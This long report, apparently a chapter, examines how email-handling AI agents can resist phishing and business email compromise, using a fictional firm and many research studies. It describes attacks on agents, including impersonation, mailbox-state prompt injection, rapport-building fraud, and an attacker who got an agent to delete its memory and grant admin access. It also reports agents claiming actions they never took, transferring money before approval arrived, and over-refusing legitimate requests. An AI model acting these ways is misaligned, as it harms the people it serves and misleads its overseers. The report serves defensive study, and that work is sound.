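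This result seems to contradict the Varonis test, where an agent running on GPT-5.4 or Gemini gave credentials to someone posing as a team lead with an urgent request. Differences in set-up may explain this. Tan and colleagues gave their agents a list of actions that included reporting the email, which could prompt a model to check for phishing. Pinchy had a mailbox full of realistic work and a production problem to solve. It would be unwise to conclude from AgentPhishing that agents are generally safe from people who pretend to be the boss.

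The agents in AgentPhishing also had no mailbox records, calendar or contact list, so they could not check whether anyone had met on Thursday. The study therefore measures how strongly claimed history influences a model with nothing else to consult. Recorded history might have exposed many of the same emails, but the study did not test this. An agent also cannot solve the problem by distrusting every email that continues a task, since much genuine business correspondence does the same.

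### Rules in the system prompt

The easiest defence is to give the agent a better rule in its system prompt, its operator's standing instructions. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models with 10 system prompts on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing with real malicious links. In each of the 220,000 judgments, the model decided whether to proceed with an email's links or block them.

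The prompt's wording made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, let through less than 1% of phishing under a prompt that put security first and 97% under one that put efficiency first. Across all the models, an average of 7% of phishing got through under the security-first prompt, but the models also blocked 57% of legitimate emails. Under the efficiency-first prompt, they let through 55% of phishing and still blocked 26% of legitimate emails.

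Litvak then tried a more specific rule, which told the model to check whether the domain of the sender matched the domains of the links. GPT-4o-mini now caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate emails. The improvement had two weaknesses:

- Attackers can satisfy the rule. Seventy-three of the phishing emails used a single domain, registered by the attacker, for both the sender and the link. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of these. Litvak examined the longer answers in which models had let such emails through, and in 98% of them the reasoning was consistent with treating the match as a sign of legitimacy.
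- Legitimate senders can break it. In the main test, 98.4% of legitimate emails had matching domains, which is far tidier than real mail, where colleagues routinely share links to outside services. On 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%.

A narrow rule could also make a good detector miss more phishing. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of phishing on average under the general prompts but 75.4% under a domain-matching prompt, apparently because it stopped weighing other signs. However, it also blocked 81.2% of legitimate emails under the general prompts.

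The rule fails against a prepared attacker because it compares one part of the message with another, and the attacker wrote both. An attacker can also write a signature that matches the display name, or a quoted thread that fits the invoice above it. Consistency checks catch careless forgeries, but to catch a prepared attacker, the agent needs a reference that the sender did not write. Litvak therefore expects that agents will need outside tools, such as lookups of a domain's age.

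### Checking a claimed identity against a reference

Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *PiMRef*, built a phishing detector that checks a sender's claimed identity against a knowledge base of official email domains. A small language model picks out the phrases in an email that indicate who the sender claims to be, and any that urge the reader to act. The detector then looks up the claimed organization, allowing for misspellings, and raises an alarm if the email asks for action and the sender's domain is not listed for that organization. When a sender claims to be a colleague, the detector checks that sender and recipient share a domain.

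The first version of the knowledge base linked 3,650 organizations to 4,536 domains. For tests, Liu and colleagues used a language model to write 14,672 emails tailored to the public profiles of 681 researchers:

| Detector | Tailored phishing caught | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PiMRef | 86.4% | 1.2% |
| ChatSpamDetector, which asks GPT-4 to judge the email | 76.0% | 9.9% |
| SpamAssassin, a common spam filter | 0.15% | 0.8% |

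The harmless emails came from a separate collection of 2,103. On a larger set of 90,155 emails, PiMRef flagged 250, or 0.28%. Its advantage over the GPT-4 detector comes partly from the lookup. A fake invitation to a robotics conference may come from an address that looks suitable, and a model without a reference cannot detect that the conference uses a different domain.

PiMRef missed phishing emails in which the sender claimed no clear identity, and some in which the call to action was indirect. Most of its false alarms were emails that legitimate organizations sent through an outside service or from a sister company's domain. It is not designed to detect hijacked accounts. Liu and colleagues leave those cases to other signals, such as anomalies in the sender's history. Detectors built on real correspondence use these anomalies.

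At Marlow, PiMRef would catch a fraudster writing from "Tamcastings" if its knowledge base included Tarn. A small foundry probably wouldn't be included at first. PiMRef can add an organization by searching the web for its official site and addresses, which takes about seven minutes, but it leaves the entry unresolved if it finds too little evidence. Even with Tarn added, PiMRef would verify only the company, so someone who writes from Tarn's domain and signs as "Head of Finance" would pass the check whatever their job is.

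### Asking the system that knows

Some claims concern the recipient's own systems, which makes them much easier to check. A sender can falsely report that the recipient's mailbox is full, for example, and present a harmful action as the repair. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, tested defences against this kind of prompt injection in 480 trials with six models:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
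|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| A model that looks for claims about the mailbox's state | 69.6% |
| A prompt rule to treat such claims as unverified | 60.6% |
| An audit of whether the agent's actions fit the user's task | 37.5% |
| Limits on the agent's tools according to the task | 26.7% |
| A check of the claim with the mail provider, and of the action against the task | 0% |

The prompt rule is correct, since a statement in an email body about the state of the mailbox is only a claim. Yet most of the attacks still worked, because the model still had to judge whether the claim was true. The successful defence gave that job to software, which queried the provider for the mailbox's real state before any action that depended on it and blocked the action if the email contradicted that state. If the claim was true, the software still checked whether the user's task allowed the action, because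 even a full mailbox does not justify sending its contents to a stranger.

Zero successes in 480 trials is a strong result, though it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Wu and colleagues designed the defence for this attack, and its two checks worked together, so the result does not show how well the provider check would work alone. The method also requires a system that records the fact being claimed, as a mail provider does for a full mailbox. Marlow has no comparable system for checking whether Ana Reyes runs Tarn's finance office.

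### When the agent has the right address

An agent with a trustworthy reference must still use it properly. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a store of invented passwords and personal details for 15 fictional services. In one setting, a user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in. In another, the agent only had to sort an inbox. The researchers paired phishing cases with legitimate ones and recorded what the agent submitted.

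When users asked the agents to sign in, the models leaked information in 19.9% to 76.7% of phishing cases. The agents leaked less when sorting an inbox, but mainly because they did less. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of phishing cases and left 88.3% of legitimate requests undone. Cautious wording from the user strengthened this pattern, and the five closed-source models leaked in at most 3.1% of cases and completed at most 4.2% of legitimate requests.

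Giving the agent the official domains and telling it to compare them with the link worked better than asking it to be cautious. In the sign-in setting, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its completion rate on legitimate tasks rose by 23.4 percentage points. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. The results show that an agent can become safer without becoming less useful, but the test cannot separate the effect of the information from that of the instruction because it changed both together.

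The agents often applied the comparison too narrowly, checking the site's name but not whether the connection was encrypted. When users asked it to sign in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 9.4% of cases with a misspelled domain and in 90.6% of cases with the right domain on an unencrypted page. The benchmark treats both as phishing, although the unencrypted page is a less obvious fraud. Such pages account for just over a third of the model's leaks in that setting. An email agent could make a similar mistake by confirming that Tarn's domain is correct and then accepting everything else in the message.

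Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether an agent could ignore a phishing link and finish a genuine task through the real site. The best model, GPT-5-mini, did so in 27.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 never leaked in this test, but it never finished the task. In half of the cases, the agent's store of account details included the full sign-in address. In the other half, the agent had only the official domain, which appeared in a genuine earlier email. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 38.1% of cases with the stored address and 17.3% with the old email, and four other models also did better with the stored address. Part of the gap may come from having to turn a domain into a full address. But the agents usually failed to use the old email, even though this record of past correspondence was in the same inbox as the phishing message.

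## Records of past correspondence

The old email that those agents failed to use held one helpful fact, a company's domain. An archive can show much more. Suppose Marlow has 200 messages from Ana Reyes, spread over four years. Software can work out from them how she normally deals with Marlow, and the agent can compare today's request with that pattern. The findings in this table are invented:

| What software can compute | What it might find for Reyes | How an outsider could match it |
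|---|---|---|
| First contact | Four years ago | Start writing early and wait |
| Frequency and spread | 200 messages on 150 different days | Write regularly for months |
| Replies | Marlow's staff answered 130 of the messages | Get staff to answer |
| Usual addresses | One address at Tarn | Take over her mailbox |
| Usual requests | Overdue invoices, delivery dates, copies of documents | Learn what her job involves |
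| Writing style | Short sentences, no greeting | Copy a few of her emails |

Replies are better evidence than incoming mail, because a stranger can send Marlow any number of messages but can't write Marlow's answers. That advantage disappears if the agent answers routine mail by itself, since a stranger could then get ten replies by asking ten harmless questions. The count should therefore include only replies that people wrote.

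The profile also has to come from a period when the real owner controlled the account. Shah and colleagues, who profiled logins rather than messages, used a month of activity that ended a month before the first known sign of compromise. They still had to assume that no attacker had been active earlier. Marlow's software could leave the latest few weeks of mail out of Reyes's profile, but the profile would then include less information about new suppliers.

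### Familiarity and precedent

Two hundred emails make Reyes familiar, but they don't make every request from her routine. Familiarity is evidence about who is writing. Precedent is evidence that this person has made this kind of request before, and that Marlow had good reason to grant it. Sorting her messages by what she asked for might give:

| Request from Reyes | Past messages |
|---|---|
| Pay an overdue invoice | 120 |
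| Confirm or change a delivery date | 55 |
| Send a copy of a document | 25 |
| Change Tarn's bank details | 0 |

A system that only counts messages treats all four requests alike, while one that sorts the messages by type would find plenty of support for sending Reyes a copy of an invoice and none for changing the bank account.

The lack of an earlier bank change in Reyes's 200 messages is weaker evidence of fraud than it looks. Even if Reyes announced a bank change in one of every 500 messages, there would be a 67% chance of finding none among 200. Suppliers rarely change banks, so many genuine announcements will also lack a precedent. The missing precedent therefore warrants the usual call-back rather than a refusal.

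If the archive does hold an earlier bank change, it is useful for showing how the change was made. For example, Tarn's finance office may have sent a letter three years ago, and a Marlow clerk may have phoned to confirm it. An email from Reyes alone would then depart from Tarn's earlier practice, which is a better reason for suspicion than the lack of any precedent.

However, a precedent does not prove that the sender has authority to make a new request. The clerk may have accepted the earlier change without checking it, or Tarn may since have given the job to someone else. The earlier change could also be a fraud that nobody has noticed. A good record of precedent would therefore include who confirmed each request and how. Email archives often lack this information because people confirm requests by telephone.

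A language model could sort old requests this way, but the main detectors that researchers and security companies have built on past mail mostly measure familiarity.

### Detectors that learn from past mail

Stringhini and Thonnard's IdentityMailer (2015) learned each employee's habits from the timing, metadata and writing style of their emails. If a new email didn't fit those habits, the system flagged it as an attack. Ho and colleagues put its false alarm rate at 1% to 10% and consider that unusable in practice. At an organization whose staff send 10,000 emails a day, that rate would produce 100 to 1,000 false alarms daily.

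Habits are among the few things a hijacker might fail to reproduce. But if a fifth of frauds come from genuine accounts, a check on Reyes's habits would have to expose about 84% of hijackers before Marlow could sensibly skip the $15 call, even if the check exposed every outsider and never raised a false alarm. Timing is unlikely to expose that many, because Ho and colleagues found that more than 80% of the attacks they studied took place during the account owner's normal working hours.

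Gascon and colleagues (2018) ignored the wording of messages and profiled senders by how their messages were put together. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) described BEC-Guard, a system that made narrower use of history. BEC-Guard, which the security company Barracuda Networks sells, looks for outsiders who pose as employees of the company they are writing to. Barracuda trained it on a year of mail from 1,500 customers, about 2.5 billion emails.

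BEC-Guard first examines an email's header, using features such as the addresses an employee normally writes from, how common the employee's name is, and the sender's domain. If a message carries the finance director's name but comes from an address she has never used, it probably goes on to a second step, which examines the text or the links for signs of fraud. Splitting the work helped because fewer than one in 50,000 emails was a BEC attack, and the team only had to label the content of messages that already looked like impersonation. Cidon and colleagues warn against relying too much on writing style, since many attackers take great care to make their emails look legitimate.

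Ho and colleagues built a detector for attacks sent from employees' own hijacked accounts, which are outside BEC-Guard's main target. They used 113 million emails that employees of 92 organizations sent in 2018. They tested the detector on later mail from 52 of the organizations and on mail from the other 40, which they had kept out of training. The detector considers only emails with links. It takes account of how many recipients a message has because the attacker had written to at least 25 people from 95% of the hijacked accounts that users reported in the training period.

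This detector would probably not help with Reyes's message, which has no link and may have gone to Marlow alone. Marlow also lacks the records the detector needs, which are the outgoing mail of the organization whose account the attacker controls. If 40 customers had received the same notice, Tarn could see that in its outgoing mail, but Marlow would see only its own copy.

*A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (Brabec, Šrajer and colleagues, 2023) describes CAPE, a detector in which frequency has a more explicit role. Cisco had run CAPE for over two years by the time of the paper. It has more than 90 small detectors for signals such as urgency, requests for credentials and disguised addresses. Most of these signals also occur in harmless mail. Each detector produces a score from 0 to 1, and CAPE flags the email if the weighted sum of the scores is high enough.

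One of the detectors detects rare communication. It uses the number of emails the two parties have exchanged and their spread over time, so contact on many separate days counts for more than a burst on one day. It also distinguishes a sender who is new to one employee from one who is new to the whole company. Another detects frequent communication, which Brabec and colleagues call one of the strong signs that an email is harmless.

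CAPE can stop analyzing an email once it finds strong enough evidence that the email is harmless, which saves computing time. But if frequent contact is enough to trigger this and someone hijacks Reyes's mailbox, her history would make the hijacker's message look safe and let it skip the remaining checks.

The published results use different measures, so the false alarm figures below convert them to a common scale:

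| System | What it looks for | False alarms per million emails | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdentityMailer | Departures from a sender's habits | 10,000 to 100,000 | |
| BEC-Guard | Outsiders posing as employees | About 0.2 | 98.2% of its alarms were correct |
| Ho and colleagues' detector | Phishing links from employees' accounts | Fewer than 4 | Caught 87.3% of known attacks |
| CAPE | BEC and sophisticated phishing | At most about 25 | Over 80% of its alarms were correct, apart from one brief drop |

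The CAPE figure is an estimate. Brabec and colleagues think that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 emails is a BEC attack, or at most 100 per million. If CAPE caught all 100 and four out of five of its alarms were correct, it would raise 25 false alarms per million emails.

False alarms fell sharply after 2015, mainly because the later systems looked for particular attacks instead of any unusual behavior. How many attacks they miss is much less certain. Brabec and colleagues say they can't measure this because nobody knows which attacks got through. They estimate the share of alarms that are correct by having a team member examine 10 to 50 randomly chosen flagged emails each working day. The 87.3% in the lateral phishing study covers only attacks that someone had reported or a detector had found. Employees at Barracuda and Cisco also helped evaluate their own companies' systems.

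More recent detectors don't necessarily use more history. *PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the parts of a single email with one another. It extracts 40 types of item, including the sender's domain, brand names, and the displayed and real destinations of links, and scores how closely each pair matches. An attacker who poses as a bank but sends from an unrelated domain can't remove that mismatch by writing well.

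Shang and colleagues tested this by padding malicious emails with innocent words. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. PhishSigma++'s score fell only slightly, from 0.968 to 0.958, while a filter based on individual words scored 0.024 on the padded emails. Half of the test emails were malicious, so the scores don't show how many false alarms a normal inbox would produce.

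The method could help when the archive holds nothing about a sender. It is less useful against a hijacked account, and Shang and colleagues exclude abuse of authenticated domains from the attacks they consider.

### What language models do with history

A language model can read old messages directly, without a separate program to turn them into scores. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what happens when it does. The study simulated office email using about 34,000 real messages among 149 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose mail became public through legal proceedings. Language models played the employees, and some controlled hijacked accounts and sent phishing emails to colleagues.

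Each recipient saw a description of its own role, its recent email and its earlier exchanges with the sender. The instructions warned that the sender's account might be compromised. The recipient could mark the message as phishing, ignore it, open an attachment or click a link, and the attack succeeded only if it did one of the last two. Miao and colleagues generated about 100 phishing emails for each kind of attack:

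| What the attacker did | Phishing emails missed |
|---|---|
| Wrote to a random colleague without seeing earlier mail | 22% |
| Wrote to the account's most frequent contact without seeing earlier mail | 21% |
| Wrote to a random colleague after reading recent mail | 33% |
| Wrote to the most frequent contact after reading recent mail | 49% |
| Did the same, with a supporting message from a second hijacked account | 75% |

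Familiarity alone made almost no difference. When the attacker had not read any past correspondence, recipients did equally well whether a message appeared to come from a random colleague or a frequent contact. They did worse when the attacker could use the shared history to write a more convincing message. Two familiar people who support the same request look like independent evidence, but one attacker may control both mailboxes, as the last row shows.

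The recipients were not more careful with people they heard from less often. Miao and colleagues compared several work relationships using AUC, a score that is 1 when phishing is perfectly separated from legitimate mail and 0.5 when the separation is no better than chance. The score was 0.62 when the attacker used a teammate's account, 0.52 for an occasional contact in another unit and 0.46 for a boss's boss. The researchers suggest that requests from another unit look normal because such contacts rely on formal email, whereas teammates have other ways to talk.

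Whether recipients caught an email seems to have depended heavily on what it asked for. When attackers had read recent mail and wrote to frequent contacts, the recipients caught all of the roughly 20 emails designed to steal login details but missed 11 of the 12 meant to gather information for a later attack. People may be suspicious of a password request from anyone, but a question about a project looks like ordinary work.

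These results don't show whether history made the recipients safer, because every recipient had it and Miao and colleagues varied only what the attacker could see. Testing this would require giving the same models the same emails with and without the archive, including enough legitimate requests to show whether the archive also prevents false alarms. The simulated recipients also ran on GPT-4o-mini, so current models may do better.

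### Replies inside real threads

In thread hijacking, an attacker who controls a mailbox replies within a genuine conversation, so a search for the original messages succeeds.

In one example from the Enron simulation, two employees had discussed what Ken Lay, a senior figure at Enron, should raise in a negotiation the next day. The attacking model replied as one of them, agreed that the timing was critical, and added a link that supposedly led to related discussions. Without access to recent mail, the model wrote a much vaguer message with a malicious attachment, which it called the final version of a report "we discussed last week".

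In Ho and colleagues' 2018 data, only 7% of attacks used targeted messages. Most relied on generic lures, such as a shared document or a warning about the recipient's account, probably because reading someone's mail and writing a suitable reply takes effort. A language model greatly reduces that effort.

An agent can still separate what the thread establishes from what the new message adds. If a reply comes from Reyes's mailbox in a real thread about the $48,000 invoice, the thread is good evidence that Marlow owes the money but no evidence for the new account number, which first appears in the reply. The agent should treat the number as a new request and look for support elsewhere.

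Asking "Is this really you?" in the same thread doesn't confirm the sender's identity. In one attack that Ho and colleagues describe, the attacker answered recipients who questioned the email and deleted all traces of it from the hijacked mailbox, so the real owner had little chance of noticing.

### Trust built over several messages

Attackers who haven't hijacked an account can still build a history of correspondence with the recipient. Cidon and colleagues examined 3,000 randomly chosen BEC attacks and found that in 12.2% of them the attacker first tried to establish rapport, often just by asking whether the recipient was available. In the vast majority of these cases, the attacker asked for a wire transfer after getting a reply. The first message contains almost nothing for a detector to find, and by the second, the recipient has already corresponded with the attacker.

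He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, tested longer versions of this tactic on AI agents that could make payments and use personal data. SEA covers messages in general, not only email. A model posing as a trusted contact chatted with the agent, introduced a topic and made a series of growing requests, perhaps $50 for parking at first and later $3,000 for a surgery deposit. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorized transfer or leaked sensitive information. The following results come from the Chinese half of the 320 tasks:

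| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Claims the agent checked, of those it could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 9.9% |

Every model checked less than a third of the claims, and DeepSeek-v4, which checked the most, was among the easiest to defraud. Checking cannot help if the agent pays before it gets an answer or ignores what it learns. It can also fail when the attacker's accomplices control the verification channels and confirm the false story, as they did in a quarter of the tasks.

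A safety prompt cut the attack success rate from 18.1% to 0.6% on GPT-5.4, but only from 61.8% to 36.9% on GLM-5. It also increased the number of times GLM-5 claimed to have taken an action it had not taken, from 187 to 221. One agent in the study said it had called the police, but it had not used any tool to do so.

A false claim of this kind by an email agent could corrupt the archive. If Marlow's agent writes "I have confirmed this with Tarn's finance office" without contacting anyone, the next search will find what looks like a confirmed precedent. The software should record a confirmation only when a log shows that the call or message took place.

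Small favors create a similar problem, because each one the agent grants becomes part of the sender's record. Marlow could reduce the risk by ignoring precedents from the current conversation and by not counting a small payment as precedent for a large one. An attacker could still wait between requests, though CAPE's preference for contact spread over many days would slow him down.

### Legitimate first contacts

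Distrusting anyone without a long history would be a poor response to these attacks. Brabec and colleagues give the example of an email in which "John" tells Bob he needs something done and asks when Bob is free. The text could come from a colleague or a fraudster, and only the history between John and Bob can help to tell which. But if John had just joined the company, he would have no history with Bob even if his email were legitimate.

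Legitimate emails can also show an employee's name with an unfamiliar address. Cidon and colleagues list employees who forward work from personal accounts, outsiders who share an employee's name, and services such as LinkedIn and Salesforce that send notifications on an employee's behalf. These services may also direct replies to a different address so that their systems can record them. A program that relies only on the employee's normal habits can mistake any of these emails for impersonation.

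Marlow can learn more about a first-time sender by searching more of its records. A new clerk at Tarn has no history with the payables mailbox, but others at Tarn's domain do, and Marlow's purchasing staff may have been writing to the clerk for months. Software can therefore look for past correspondence with the clerk, with anyone at the supplier, and across all of Marlow.

Wider searches give weaker support, though. Four years of mail from Tarn show that Marlow does business with the foundry. If that history counted in favor of every request from Tarn's domain, an attacker who took over any mailbox there would benefit from Reyes's good record. Supplier-level history may be enough for sending a new clerk a copy of Tarn's own invoice, but not for changing a bank account.

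### History that stays in one channel

A sender's record is useful only if the agent can find it when the sender appears somewhere else. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent failed to do this. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. Many of the researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the platform that Varonis used for Pinchy.

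One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused to cooperate further and said that such requests should go to Chris. The second researcher then changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because Discord user IDs stay the same when display names change, and Ash noticed the mismatch.

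The attacker then opened a private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". From there, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. It accepted the display name and the tone of the messages as proof of ownership, and started preparing to shut down its system when asked. The attacker also got Ash to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past interactions, change its name, and give him administrative access.

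This is a single case on a chat service, so it doesn't show how often agents make the mistake. But the same thing could happen at Marlow. Suppose the payables agent refuses a bank change requested from a domain that resembles Tarn's, and the fraudster then writes to the purchasing department's agent. If the second agent cannot see the refusal, the fraudster can try again without the first attempt counting against them.

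Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions so the agent can check it in every channel. They note that this becomes harder when an agent works across several services without a shared, reliable identifier. The closest equivalent in email is the full address.

The gap can also hurt honest senders. If Reyes writes from a private address while Tarn's mail server is down, her four years of history aren't automatically linked to that address. The agent shouldn't link them just because the message has her name on it, since that would make it vulnerable to the trick that fooled Ash. It could contact her at a phone number already on file and link the addresses once she confirms that both are hers.

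## Organization charts and records of delegated authority

A phone call can confirm that both addresses belong to Reyes, but it doesn't show what she is allowed to ask for. Marlow's records are more direct evidence of what people inside the company are allowed to ask for. The simplest of these is the organization chart, which lists a company's posts, usually with the people who hold them, and shows who reports to whom.

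From the chart, the agent can learn that Marlow's payables manager reports to the finance director, who is Marlow's chief financial officer, and that she reports to the chief executive. If someone writes as "the finance director's new deputy", the agent can check whether that post exists. But the chart omits most of what the agent needs to know about money:

- Approval limits. The finance director outranks the payables manager, but the chart doesn't show how much either may spend.
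- Project roles. An engineer may control the budget for a new production line without managing anybody.
- Temporary delegation. The payables manager may hold some of the finance director's powers while she is on leave.
- Rights over people in other departments. A security officer may be able to make the head of sales change his password, although neither reports to the other.

### Who may approve what

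A delegation-of-authority record is an organization's list of who may approve what, and up to what amount. Marlow's might include these entries:

| Post | Action | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Payables manager | Release payment of an approved invoice | $10,000 |
| Finance director | Release payment of an approved invoice | $100,000 |
| Finance director and chief executive together | Release payment of an approved invoice | $500,000 |
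| Purchasing manager | Sign an order with an existing supplier | $50,000 |

A person's authority depends on the action as much as on their rank or the amount involved. Under New West End Company's *Financial Approval Matrix* (2022), unbudgeted capital spending of £30,000 needs approval from both the chief executive and the head of finance. Yet either of them alone can release an electronic payment of £60,000 on an approved invoice, presumably because somebody has already accepted the bill. Some powers belong to one post regardless of seniority. For example, Florida Tech's *Approval Matrix* (2020) allows only the chief financial officer to create bank accounts.

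The agent often needs the organization chart as well as the record of delegated authority. At Royal Roads University (2023), a transaction above a budget holder's limit needs approval from someone higher up who has enough authority for the amount. The record gives the limits, and the chart shows who is higher up.

Someone can also get around a limit on single transactions by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated workplaces staffed by AI agents. In one, several customer-service agents could each compensate a customer up to a local limit, and the company capped the total for each customer. The agents' combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. An email agent therefore has to check what Marlow has already paid as well as the amount of the current payment.

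### A payment that needs two approvers

Suppose the agent receives an email from the finance director's real address. It tells the agent to release $180,000 to a machine-tool maker today and says that the chief executive has agreed. The invoice is genuine, the bank account is the usual one, and the message passes DMARC.

The chart shows that she is the most senior person in finance and that everyone who handles payments works for her. But the delegation record shows that $180,000 is above her own limit and also needs the chief executive's approval. Her email counts as only one of the two approvals, even though she says he agrees, so the agent should hold the payment and ask him. Such rules are common. KnowledgeLeader's *Disbursement Authorization Policy*, a sample for companies to adapt, requires two approvers for every wire transfer.

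The answer is the same whether the finance director wrote the email or someone hijacked her mailbox. The rule also protects Marlow if the finance director is dishonest or has misread the invoice. But it protects Marlow much less if both approvals arrive by email, since one attacker may control both mailboxes.

An approval also covers a particular amount, and it has to come before the payment. In one run of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, an agent running on Gemini had a manager's approval to transfer $43,650. It then found evidence that the correct amount was $51,800 and requested approval for that. The agent saw that this request was still pending but transferred the larger sum anyway. The manager approved it about three minutes later. The run scored zero because the agent had no authority for the larger transfer at the time. In another run, a Gemini agent waited for the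 approval and received full marks.

### Apparent authority

The law has long dealt with people who seem to have more authority than they do. A company (the "principal") may have to honor a deal that its representative (the "agent", in the legal rather than the software sense) had no permission to make.

Under section 2.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, a representative has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that he may act for the principal, and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations" (Open Casebook, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*). Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that a manifestation can be something the principal says or does. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, adds that the representative's own acts alone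 can never establish apparent authority.

Reyes therefore adds no evidence of her authority by signing herself "Head of Finance". If Tarn had written to its customers to introduce her as the person who handles bank details, that letter would be evidence of her authority because it came from Tarn.

A principal can also make a manifestation by giving someone a job. Barnes (2021) quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1891 remark that employing a representative leads the public to understand that he has certain powers. Nolo's legal dictionary entry *Apparent Authority* describes an employee who presents a contract on company stationery to a customer. The customer may believe that the employee can sign for the company, and the company is then bound even if he can't.

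An email that passes DMARC is like a letter on company stationery, since Tarn has authorized the use of its domain. But Tarn probably gives every employee a mailbox, so having one is poor evidence of authority to change bank details. Reyes's job gives Marlow reason to believe she can discuss an invoice, but much less reason to believe she can redirect the payment.

A more basic problem with the parallel is that the doctrine mostly settles who bears a loss after it happens. Marlow might have a good argument that Tarn must bear it, but the $48,000 would still be in a stranger's account.

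The doctrine fits even less well inside Marlow. An outside seller can't see Marlow's approval limits and may have to rely on the finance director's title, but Marlow's own software can read the record. The Restatement's test for actual authority, in section 2.01, fits better. A representative has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to her, that the principal wants her to act as she does. A finance director who knows the two-approver rule could hardly believe that Marlow wants her to release $180,000 alone.

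The email agent is also not an agent in the legal sense. Kleinberger (2011), in a treatise on agency law, notes that a computer program cannot be one, even when it serves as an intermediary. But the legal rule that evidence of authority must come from whoever can grant it carries over to email.

### Deferring to a senior person in an emergency

Following the record strictly can be expensive. Suppose the machine-tool maker will cancel Marlow's delivery unless it receives the money by five o'clock. The cancellation would cost Marlow $5,000, and the chief executive is on a plane. The finance director is accountable for Marlow's money, knows more about the purchase than the agent does, and can explain herself to the chief executive tomorrow. Many managers would want a human clerk to pay in this situation.

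On cost alone, paying without the second approval makes sense if the chance of losing the $180,000 is below about 2.8%, since the expected loss is then less than $5,000. The chance is probably well below that for an ordinary message from the finance director, but messages that ask an agent to skip an approval because of a deadline are riskier. If Marlow's agent made exceptions for emergencies, any fraudster who found out would claim to have one.

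Marlow can write a rule for emergencies into the record in advance. KnowledgeLeader's *Approval and Authorization Policy*, another sample, lets the president or chief financial officer approve exceptions, but only within the limits of their own authority. Under a rule like that, the finance director still couldn't release $180,000 alone. Marlow could instead name a deputy to approve payments when nobody can reach the chief executive. The agent would then prepare the payment and phone the deputy, and wouldn't need to judge whether the emergency was real.

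### Whether models respect limits as well as rank

An agent with the right records must still apply them, and models have little built-in support for this. Developers usually give models a fixed order of priority among sources of instructions, such as placing the operator above the user. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this order typically has fewer than five levels. Emails from a payables manager and a finance director would normally have the same priority, because the model receives both as text fetched by a tool.

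Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on requests from several people with stated levels of authority. In one task, the model had to choose which requests to accept when, for example, a chief executive wanted to halt a project and an engineer wanted to continue it. The higher authority was supposed to prevail. In another, the model guarded restricted information, such as salaries, while some users falsely claimed authorization. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models:

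| Model | Choosing the right requests (F1) | Keeping information from unauthorized users | Helping authorized users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 95.9 | 57.9 |

The better models can follow a clearly stated hierarchy. Several protected information partly by failing to help people who were entitled to it. Protection could also weaken during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, for example, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

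A high score in the first column wouldn't make an agent safe at Marlow, because an agent following the rule "the higher authority prevails" would release the $180,000. Yang and colleagues call their fixed hierarchy a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation. They argue that authority in real systems should come from explicit policies that people can audit.

Ma and colleagues tested whether power distorts a model's judgment of evidence. AI reviewers investigated an incident that had an internal cause, but someone at the company blamed an outside vendor. The reviewers publicly endorsed this false explanation in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20% when it came from a vice president with power over them. They also opened fewer evidence records when the explanation came from the vice president. Four of the ten models never endorsed it.

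In a smaller follow-up, power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while a grander title without that power didn't raise it at all. There were only 12 runs in each condition, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, Marlow's payables agent would be most likely to defer wrongly to the finance director, who runs the department it serves.

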